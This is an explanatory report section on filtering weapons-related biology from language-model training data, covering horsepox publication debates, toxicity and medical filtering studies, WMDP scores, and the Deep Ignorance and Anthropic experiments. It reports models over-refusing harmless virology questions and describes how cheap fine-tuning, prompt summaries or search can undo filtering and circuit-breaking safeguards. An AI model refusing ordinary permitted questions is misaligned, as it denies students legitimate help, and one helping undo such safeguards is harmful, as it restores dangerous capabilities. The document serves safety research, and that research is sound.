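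Restraint is hard to maintain because one person can end it for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects all the others. Even if every member means well, the group will take the step too often, because only one member needs to overestimate the benefits.

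If *n* people independently consider a harmful step and each has a probability *p* of wrongly taking it, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a paper that nobody should publish goes to ten journals in turn, and each has a one in ten chance of misjudging it, the chance that one of them accepts it is about 65 per cent. Inglesby makes the same point about horsepox, arguing that a paper may be rejected by several journals but needs only one to accept it.

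As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. Its drawback is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. A critical forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the three philosophers concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The principle seems most reasonable for irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous method.

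Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether the horsepox work was an example of the unilateralist's curse. It fits only partly, because Evans did consult people and the journal's committee was unanimous. But the committee relied on its own scientific expertise, and McFadden said that "everyone in the pox virus community pretty much knows everyone else". Reviewers with the same background tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would have helped less than adding a few security experts.

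The curse applies directly to open-weight models. If six companies can each build a model that is highly capable in dangerous biology and five filter the material out, the sixth can still publish its weights and make the knowledge available to everyone. Filtering by any one company therefore achieves less, which is a good reason for companies to agree on common filters, as the Singapore Consensus recommends.

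### The case for openness

Defenders often need the same facts as attackers. The main argument for publishing the H5N1 papers was that they would help flu surveillance, and DiEuliis and Gronvall report that the attempt to share the details only with experts proved unworkable. They add that in the United States, unpublished research of this kind can fall under export controls, in which case scientists need a licence even to discuss it with foreign colleagues.

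Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. Lewis and colleagues report that this decision severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment, and that when other laboratories finally received samples, their tests contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and that existing antitoxins did not work against it. Withholding the sequence had made the toxin seem more dangerous than it was and delayed the correction.

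Secrecy also faces a political objection. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. If an AI company refuses to describe its filters, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting the public or hiding poor work.

Finally, a determined state can usually find or rediscover the facts. Lewis and colleagues accept this but show that the risk of publishing them depends on who the likely attackers are. Publishing easily discovered facts mostly helps defenders if the attackers are few and highly skilled, since they probably know those facts already. But it can be dangerous if there are many unskilled attackers, because a lot of them would never have worked the facts out. Millions of people can use a public chatbot, and most of them have no relevant training, so the argument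 about states does little to justify putting the material in one.

Gigi Gronvall is an author of both this argument for caution and the assessment defending publication of the horsepox paper. The disagreement is often about a particular case rather than about whether information can be dangerous.

### "It is already public"

Defenders of the horsepox paper and defenders of unfiltered training data both say that the information is already available. Bostrom calls it a mistake to conclude that further discussion of public information can do no harm. Lewis and colleagues are more sympathetic to this argument. They consider information highly dangerous only if it adds significantly to what is already widely available, a standard that would exclude most textbook biology.

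They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece matters little while many others are missing, and the hardest pieces to find matter most. But someone has to collect the pieces, see that they fit together and understand them, and a fact can be public for years before anyone does this for a novice. Andreas Nitsche, a virologist at the Robert Koch Institute in Berlin, objected to the horsepox paper for this reason. In a *Science* article quoted by Gizmodo, he said that anyone who wanted to re-create another poxvirus now had the instructions "in one place". Inglesby also thought it unwise to publish the full details in a single paper, even if none of them was a major advance.

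Training a language model on scattered documents could have a similar effect and go further, because users can ask the model questions. Part of the defence of the horsepox paper was that methods sections are brief and written for experts. DiEuliis and Gronvall argue that this limits who could misuse them. A model that can explain the jargon, fill in omitted steps and suggest why an attempt failed would weaken that protection, even if it had learned only from public sources.

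The evidence for this claim varies in strength. The comments by Nitsche, Inglesby and Endy are expert judgements about one paper, and other experts disagreed with them. The high cost of assembling the standard collection of proxy papers is firmer evidence, but only for the value of sorting. Uplift studies test the claim most directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found their results mixed.

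Leaving the horsepox paper out of the training data may do little to reduce risk. Much of what a laboratory scientist knows is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, so a model can't learn it from text. A model may also remember little of a paper that occurs once among billions of documents. And if the model can search the web, it may find the paper anyway, in which case filtering achieves little unless the developer also restricts what the model can retrieve.

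Public availability is a good reason to keep general biology in a training set, because removing it would lose a lot of useful knowledge and add little protection, but it is a poor reason to keep the few documents that explain the hardest steps or combine the information into a complete method. A filter that checks only whether each document is public will miss this difference. A better test is how much a document adds to what the model could explain without it.

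### The list of what to look for

To answer that question, someone has to identify the hardest pieces, and a record of the answers would itself be dangerous. Bostrom warns that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. Esvelt faced this problem when he proposed a database of hazardous sequences that DNA suppliers could use to check orders. He wanted to keep the database private and to prevent contributing experts from knowing what the others had added.

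Developers who filter training data create several lists of this kind. Their search terms and the examples they use to train a classifier show what they consider dangerous. The documents the filter removes are even more sensitive, because together they form a sorted collection of the most hazardous material in the original data. A developer who keeps that collection, for example to train a detector, needs to guard it at least as carefully as the model.

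This limits how open a developer can be about a filter, but the botulinum case shows the danger of letting only the people who wrote the filter check it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the broad subjects the filter covers and its measured error rates, and to let several independent experts, including some from outside biology, examine the list itself in confidence.

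## Whether a model can recognise what it was not taught

Developers who filter weapons-related text out of a training set still want the model to recognise requests for help with a weapon. The objection that filtering makes this harder rests mostly on experiments with insults and hate speech. In 2026 two researchers filtered out medical text instead, and their models could still recognise it. But some of the models did badly at distinguishing one medical field from another, which is closer to what a weapons screener has to do.

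### What the toxicity studies measured

The objection goes back to an experiment in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The team trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters (weights, the usual measure of a model's size). Before training, an automatic tool, Perspective API, scored every document from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. For each of five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, the team removed all documents that scored higher and trained a new model on the rest. They also trained a model with the least toxic documents removed instead.

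The researchers then gave each model four tests of whether it could identify toxic text. Before scoring a model, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples from each test, so even the model pretrained on the most heavily filtered data had seen toxic text. Any systematic difference between the models therefore had to come from pretraining. The table gives the results for C4, a large collection of web pages, as average percentage changes relative to a model trained on the whole collection.

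| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and lowered recognition by 5.2 per cent. The same threshold lowered recognition by only 2.7 per cent on the Pile, a more varied collection that includes books, code and scientific papers.

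The individual tests behind these averages gave very different results. With the strictest C4 filter, the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell by less than one point. On the fourth round of DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. People also try to fool weapons screeners, so the DynaHate result is more worrying than the average.

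Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Longpre and colleagues list two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by almost two points on one test. The 1.4 per cent gain from removing the least toxic text is therefore weak evidence by itself, although the model trained without that text beat every other model in the table on all four tests.

The model trained on the most strictly filtered text seems to have done badly because it lost toxic text, rather than because it had less to learn from. The strictest filter removed almost 40 per cent of the text, but when the team used a different filter to remove the more than half of C4 that was least like Wikipedia and books, recognition improved slightly.

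The team advised prioritising recognition during pretraining, if necessary by removing the *least* toxic text, and curbing toxic output afterwards. This advice is reasonable for insults but poorly suited to weapons, because people can undo the later safeguards and a failure would do much more harm.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* dealt with the problem of quantity more directly by keeping the amount of clean text constant and adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, until these made up as much as 25 per cent of the training data. The researchers trained a model with about one billion parameters twice at each level. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxicity. Probes fitted to the models' internal activity were also about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan text than in the model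 with none.

The toxic text made a much bigger difference to how well the researchers could control the models through steering, a technique that shifts a model's internal activity away from a concept while the model is writing. Before steering, the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, at 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale. After weak steering it was far less toxic, at 16.3 against 36.3. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan text went above 10 per cent. It also depended on the method, as ordinary fine-tuning on good examples left the two models almost level, at 37.6 and 39.3.

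The proposed explanation is that a model has to store more concepts than it can keep separate. If it has seen few examples of a concept, it stores that concept mixed up with others, so an attempt to suppress one disturbs the rest. In a tiny artificial model, the researchers found that a rare kind of sequence became easier to separate from the others as they added more examples of it. If the same is true of weapons knowledge, a model that has seen a little of it might be harder to control than one that has seen a lot. Neither experiment tested a subject that the developer had removed almost completely.

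### Rewriting the material instead of removing it

Wu's blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) set out the intuition behind these results before the experiments were done. It compares two ways to build an anti-racist language model. If a developer removed racist documents, a capable model might still write a racist essay on request by generalising from similar text. Wu preferred to keep the documents and then fine-tune the model to argue against them. He wrote that parents who want to raise an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, not shelter the child from it. He called this "a very imperfect analogy" and offered no experiment. He also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because they would get better at inferring what they had not seen.

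Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried something in between. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had another language model rewrite the moderately harmful documents to explain the danger or the history. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned the dialogues into educational articles about ethics. They also inserted a warning marker into the harmful text that stayed in the training data, so that the model would learn to distinguish it from other text.

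They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this material and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. A model trained on the raw text complied 38.8 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 43.8 per cent with only the safest documents. It fell to 33.6 per cent when they added the rewritten documents, to 25.1 per cent with the refusal dialogues and to 23.0 per cent with the articles on ethics. Adding the warning markers, and steering the model away from text that it associated with them, lowered the figure to about 8 per cent.

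Maini and colleagues conclude that "removing risk isn't the same as building robustness". They think the model trained only on safe text did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so did not learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but the experiment measured compliance, and a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it. The team also tested the models after fine-tuning them again on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Before that step, all the versions they compared had refused nearly everything, so the figures mostly measure how well safe behaviour survives further fine-tuning.

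Rewriting works best when the harm lies in a document's attitude, as in racist propaganda. In a weapons protocol, the technical facts are the harmful part, so a rewrite has to remove them to make the document safe. This amounts to filtering out the document and leaving a summary in its place. The summary could still help a model recognise such material, since it could describe what kind of document the original was and why people restrict it. *Safety Pretraining* reports overall figures that combine many kinds of harm, including fraud and harassment, so they can't show whether such summaries would work.

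### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the objection on knowledge rather than tone of voice. They cite Wu's view that teaching a model dangerous material and then how to respond to it should work better than filtering. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

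Rathi and Radford compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. Document filtering removes a whole document if a classifier judges it to be medical. Token filtering applies only to the medical tokens, and they tested two versions of it. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them.

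The smaller cut makes sense because medical text is scattered widely. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77 per cent of the documents. The document classifier flagged only 18 per cent, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. Document filtering therefore removed a lot of harmless text and left many medical passages in place.

Both methods weakened the models' medical knowledge, but token filtering weakened it far more. Rathi and Radford measured the difference by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. For the largest model with token removal, this was less than one seven-thousandth of the compute used to train it. With document filtering, it was about one-thirtieth. They report these results as 7,000-fold and 30-fold "compute slowdowns". The filtered models also scored close to chance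 on two sets of medical exam questions. Their general knowledge held up, though token filtering slightly weakened their knowledge of biology.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is the opposite of what Wu predicted. The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from material it finds with a search tool.

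To test recognition, the researchers fitted a probe to each model to label tokens as medical or not. The probes on filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those on unfiltered ones. Probes on small models with token filtering did noticeably worse, but the gap closed in larger models. The test included biology and chemistry papers, so the probes could not succeed just by separating medicine from distant subjects such as philosophy.

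The researchers fitted the probes on about two million labelled tokens, including medical text. That is tiny compared with the billions of tokens used in pretraining, but a developer building probes to detect weapons content would still need a similar collection of labelled examples, even if the main model never trained on it.

The researchers then tried to teach the largest models to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned each model to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer everyday requests normally. Afterwards they tested the models on new questions of both kinds, and they repeated the whole procedure three times.

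The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The model with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering did poorly, refusing everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. It did better in a second version of the test, in which the researchers taught the models to refuse with a single special symbol instead of a sentence. Some of its trouble may have come from how they taught it to refuse.

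### Strange subjects and familiar words

These results seem to contradict the toxicity studies, but Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks are different. A model trained on almost no medical text only has to learn to separate text like its training data from text unlike it to refuse medical questions. Recognising toxicity is harder because toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words. For example, "vermin" is a normal word in an article about pest control but a vicious one in a post about immigrants. Training data without hate speech still contains the word, but has few examples of it being used that way.

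This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between propensities and precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when they depend on a broad field of knowledge than when they are narrower behaviours.

If the explanation is right, a filtered model should struggle to distinguish between topics within the missing subject, since all of it is equally unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this with medical papers on neurology and on infectious disease. Their probes could still separate papers in either field from non-medical text about as well as before. But probes on models with token filtering were much worse at telling the two fields apart than probes on unfiltered models or on models with document filtering.

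So token filtering, which includes the method that gave the best refusals, also did the most harm to finer distinctions. The evidence for this is weaker than for recognising medicine as a whole, because the researchers ran the two-field test only on models with 61 million parameters. Small models had also been worse at recognising medicine in general, but that gap closed with size, so this one might too.

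The same explanation may account for why models refuse poorly after document filtering. Many medical words remain in documents that are mostly about something else, so the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text is less clear. The experiments did not test this directly.

Another drawback of treating unfamiliarity as a warning sign is that many harmless things are unfamiliar. The refusal test compared health questions with everyday requests, and did not include questions about biology or about harmless subjects that the model had hardly seen. A model that learns to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar could reject a question about a rare language or an unusual branch of chemistry.

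### What this means for a weapons screener

If a developer removes all of virology from the training data and builds a screener on the resulting model, the screener should, going by the medical results, be good at recognising questions about viruses. But a student's question about how flu vaccines work and a request for help making a virus more dangerous are both about viruses. If the screener can't tell them apart, the developer has to block both or let both through.

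Suppose that users ask 10,000 questions about viruses in a day and that ten of them are dangerous. A screener that recognises only the subject flags all 10,000. A better one might catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless questions, or about 500. If filtering the training data weakened that screener so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent, it would turn away about 500 more people each day with no gain in safety. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest loss of recognition matters when nearly all the questions are harmless.

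A narrower filter, which keeps ordinary virology and removes only the documents that would help most with a weapon, would let the model learn what routine questions look like. A dangerous question might then stand out because it uses terms and ideas the model has not seen. This would work best for highly technical requests.

It would work less well for a dangerous question made of familiar parts. Someone might ask about a common laboratory technique, an ordinary virus and a change in how the virus behaves, all in ordinary textbook terms. The danger would lie in the combination, which makes the task more like recognising toxicity. Someone who knew the screener reacted to unfamiliar language could also deliberately phrase the request in plain words. The DynaHate results suggest that a filtered model would be weakest against such a person.

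A developer could divide the work between two systems. A general model without the dangerous knowledge could answer the public's questions and flag those that touch on a sensitive subject. A separate detector, trained on more detailed examples, could then judge the flagged questions. This would avoid the trade-off in the general model, but the developer would have to run and protect a second system.

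Rathi and Radford suggest another way filtering could make detection easier. A model without knowledge of a subject would have to reason through a dangerous task at length instead of answering from memory. A monitor that reads this reasoning would have much more evidence than the user's question alone. They predict this for more advanced models, and their experiments did not test it.

### Tests closer to weapons

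Later research comes closer to the real problem but does not quite address it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) compared the standard proxy questions on hazardous biology with ordinary virology questions from a general knowledge test. They argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it is supposed to withhold.

Their method trains a model to predict hazardous answers only in a specially marked context and to refuse the same questions everywhere else. They compared it with ordinary refusal training on a model with 14 billion parameters. The model refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions after ordinary training and 33 after the new method. When the questions were open-ended, it refused 95 per cent of the hazardous ones and 48 per cent of the harmless ones after ordinary training, compared with 88 and 30 per cent after the new method. This is an improvement,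 but a service that refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions would still frustrate many students.

The team then tested whether knowledge was the cause. They varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training material from 30 to 100 per cent and measured how well each model refused hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

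This is the best evidence so far that Wu's intuition applies to dangerous biology, but it does not show that filtering harms recognition. All the models had been through ordinary pretraining, and the team varied only what came afterwards. The less knowledgeable models had also learned wrong answers, and a model that has learned wrong answers about a subject may behave differently from one that was never trained on it. Lee and colleagues also assume the developer keeps control of the weights. They deliberately leave the hazardous knowledge in the model, so their method offers little to anyone who wants to release the weights publicly.

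*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) examines whether recognising harm and producing it depend on the same parts of a model. The researchers removed the weights most involved in writing harmful responses. Harmful output dropped sharply, but the models could still largely detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. However, these models had learned about harm before the weights were removed, and fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of the lost ability. The underlying knowledge was still there, which is what filtering is meant to prevent.

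*DETER* again uses medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with models of up to about one billion parameters. Its researchers filtered out medical documents, then used some of them during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At the largest size, an attacker needed about 20 times as much medical text to restore that ability as they did when the documents had only been filtered out. The researchers did not test whether the model could still recognise a medical question. This is worth testing, because training that damages a model's grasp of a subject might also damage its ability to recognise that subject.

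A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with hazardous biology in its pretraining data and one without, and build the same screener on each. Both screeners would judge pairs of routine and dangerous questions from the same field, including some that experts had written to evade detection. None of these studies ran such a test. The medical experiments used models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the two-field test used far smaller ones. The comparison would be most informative in a model large enough to understand the dangerous questions, but training such a model on hazardous biology would create the capability that filtering is supposed to prevent. Researchers would have to keep its weights secure or again use a less dangerous subject.

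## Two experiments that removed weapons-related text

In August 2025 two teams published experiments that compared models trained with and without weapons-related text. Both teams measured the models' knowledge, and one also measured how hard it was to teach a model the missing material afterwards. Neither tested whether the filtered models could still recognise a dangerous request. To filter the text, each team first had to train a detector on examples of the material it wanted to remove.

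### A test built from proxies

Both teams measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Each question has four options, so guessing yields a score of about 25 per cent. One version of the paper describes 4,157 questions, and the conference version describes 3,668.

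Publishing real weapons questions with the correct answers marked would be an information hazard. Li and colleagues therefore divided knowledge into three levels of hazard, with general biology and computing at the bottom and weapons instructions at the top. Their questions come from the middle level, which is specialist knowledge that someone would need before the dangerous step, or that closely resembles or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. They assume that a model that lacks the middle level of knowledge will also lack the top one.

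The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists then checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls.

The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private check on the public ones. Each of two models scored about the same on both sets, and this was still true after the team used an unlearning method to remove the knowledge. This is good evidence that scores on the public questions track more dangerous knowledge of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about practical help with a weapon, because the private questions also test only recall.

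Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan. High scores are now common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists results between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent on the chemistry questions for the models it compares.

Models can also score well without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. Three language models given the options but not the questions scored between 50 and 55 per cent. A result somewhat above 25 per cent may therefore reflect skill at taking tests.

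### Anthropic's 33 per cent

In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining collection for harmful information about CBRN weapons, and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of documents.

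The unfiltered model answered 33.7 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8 per cent. Anthropic reported this as a 33 per cent reduction, which counts only the part of each score above guessing:

- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing
- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 2.9 ÷ 8.7, or about 33 per cent

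Subtracting correct guesses is reasonable, since no filter can remove them, but the resulting percentage makes a small change sound large. On 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would get about 337 right, the filtered one 308 and random guessing 250. If the models guessed at random only when they couldn't answer correctly, the unfiltered model could answer about 12 per cent of the questions without guessing and the filtered one about 8 per cent.

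The difference is probably not due to chance. Chen and colleagues give each score an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the two ranges do not overlap. Those ranges allow for a reduction of between 25 and 41 per cent. The team also tried several thresholds and reported this result for one of them. Results chosen that way tend to look a little better than they would if the experiment were repeated.

The filtered model did not do significantly worse on prose, computer code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. The chemistry and biology results matter most, because the team found that an overly aggressive filter harms those subjects most. The experiment therefore suggests that an automatic filter can remove some weapons-related knowledge without measurably harming a model's ordinary chemistry and biology.

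The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports very few conclusions about frontier models. They describe their models only as medium-sized, and even the unfiltered one had too little knowledge to be useful to a weapon-maker. The effect might be bigger in a larger model. Rathi and Radford found this pattern with medicine, but warned that the trend may not continue. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt would restore the lost ability, and they recommend that others test this.

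### Teaching the filter

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of detecting harmful documents. The one that required the least computation searched for names on a list. One of the more elaborate methods used a language model trained on harmful documents and flagged any text that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. A developer who uses that method has to train one model on weapons text to keep such text out of another model's training data.

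The team had no labelled documents for comparing the methods, so it generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions. The ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering school and college science questions.

On these artificial documents, the best method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and ask it to flag violations. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of harmful text a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94.

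Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the small classifier scanned everything. The team also tried a two-step version that added Sonnet's output to the small classifier's. Surprisingly, the model trained on the resulting text had slightly more knowledge about weapons than the one trained on unfiltered text. The small classifier alone did much better, and the team chose it.

Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Real web documents differ from the artificial ones, so success on one kind may not carry over to the other. Harm may also be too subtle to define in written rules, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. If the second explanation is right, it supports the view that a detector needs to see dangerous material. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one two-step system whose parts may have worked badly together.

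The team discovered the problem only because it trained models on the filtered text. Staff had also read samples of what the filter flagged and found that they matched what it was meant to remove. That check helps find false alarms, but it can't reveal harmful documents the filter misses.

Even if a detector's knowledge is hard to misuse, training the detector requires harmful examples. In the comparison of methods, these came from an unfiltered model that would not refuse to write them. A company that filtered all its models would have to keep an older, unfiltered one secure or pay experts to write the examples.

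### *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and focused on biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Most of the text was ordinary web pages, and the last 50 billion tokens included more science and examples of instructions.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers in the WMDP biology collection. Documents that contain at least two of the terms go to the second stage, a small classifier fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. More than 90 per cent of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

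The team also tried deleting every document the blocklist caught. The "strong" filter did this in both stages of training, removing 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage and 9.4 per cent from the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, removing only 5 per cent of documents there.

Most of the deleted documents were probably harmless. On a test collection, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to catch, but these made up only 44 per cent of what it flagged. More than a third of that collection consisted of target documents. The web contains a far smaller share, so more of what the blocklist flagged there must have been mistakes. The University of Oxford nevertheless announced, in *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, that the team had removed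 "only the relevant materials".

These mistakes did little visible damage to the models' general performance. On a broad test of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 44.9 per cent, the model with the weak filter 44.8 and the one with the strong filter 43.2. The model with the weak filter had a slightly higher average over four general tests than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues concluded in their blog post that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

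That conclusion may be too optimistic for the people most likely to lose out. When the team measured harmless biology separately, it left out virology and medical genomics, which overlap with WMDP but are the subjects a vaccine researcher would want to know about. Li and colleagues had already seen such a loss with their unlearning method, which preserved college biology but sharply lowered scores on introductory virology.

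To deal with the guessing problem, O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 biology questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing the options together, by measuring the probability each model assigned to each answer separately. The table applies Anthropic's arithmetic to both experiments, using the weak filter for *Deep Ignorance*.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reduction above guessing |
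|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: WMDP weapons questions | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues: all WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 42% |
| Biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
| Biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |

The filter's effect looks larger on tests where guessing is harder, which suggests that the ordinary multiple-choice score understates how much knowledge the filter removed. There was also more knowledge to remove in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained its unfiltered model until it scored above 50 per cent on the standard biology questions.

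A weakness of both experiments is that the teams knew quite precisely what they were looking for. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the papers that WMDP's writers had used, and Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on answers to WMDP questions. Both teams showed that a developer who can identify the right documents can keep much of the knowledge out of a model. A developer concerned about real weapons has to decide which documents those are without a public test to work from.

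O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors and added the rewritten papers to the training data. This did not reliably help, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

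### The price of undoing it

Low scores at release are not hard to achieve. Li and colleagues used unlearning to cut a 34-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent. But they acknowledge that their method does not stop someone with the weights from teaching the model the material again. The main advantage claimed for filtering is that its effects last longer.

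O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on about 24,000 papers from the WMDP biology collection, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning. The team compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. That protection soon failed, even when the researchers fine-tuned only on Wikipedia articles, from which the filtered models learned no hazardous biology.

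Ten thousand steps is over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, but in October 2026 *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimated that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. It based this on the 17 hours that O'Brien and colleagues needed for four fine-tuning runs on two specialised chips. One full run would then take about ten chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Training the original model took over 15,000 chip-hours on a slightly older type of chip.

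The estimate covers only the cost of computing, for an attacker who already has suitable documents and knows how to fine-tune a model. A full recovery might cost somewhat more, because the run it is based on did not quite bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered model's level in the original experiment. Even several times the estimated cost would be trivial for any organised group.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, writing that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, because the proxy papers and questions were expensive to assemble and truly dangerous documents should be harder to find and judge. For this reason, they did not release the documents their filter removed.

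The protection therefore depends on the attacker's expertise. Someone who knows enough to compile the right papers can undo the filter for the price of a restaurant meal, but may not need much help from the model. Novices would benefit most from that help and are the least able to assemble the data. The filter's advantage against them disappears if one capable person restores the knowledge and uploads the retrained model for everyone else.

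The 10,000 steps may not be a fixed property of filtering either. In *DETER*'s experiments on medicine, a filtered model with one billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting papers is easier than answering questions, since a model can improve partly by getting used to their style. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in short runs in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, and argue that the missing data may not be what made them slow to learn.

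### Information placed in front of the model

A filtered model can get the missing information from its prompt as well as from fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of the WMDP biology papers. They asked each question with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but with it they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

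This is not surprising, because the filter removed facts about a part of biology but left the models able to read. Circuit breaking prevented the models it was applied to from using the summaries, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. But none of the combinations held up against an attacker who could also fine-tune the model.

#### Search tools weaken the protection

Many assistants can now search the web, where most of the filtered documents came from. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that can look up documents, found that they gave harmful answers most often when one of the documents contained the answer, even if it came from an ordinary source such as Wikipedia. The test measures willingness to answer as well as knowledge, so it also applies to models trained on unfiltered data.

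O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information with a search tool, its user could have found it without the model. This argument holds for a single fact but is less convincing for a project that a novice could not follow without help.

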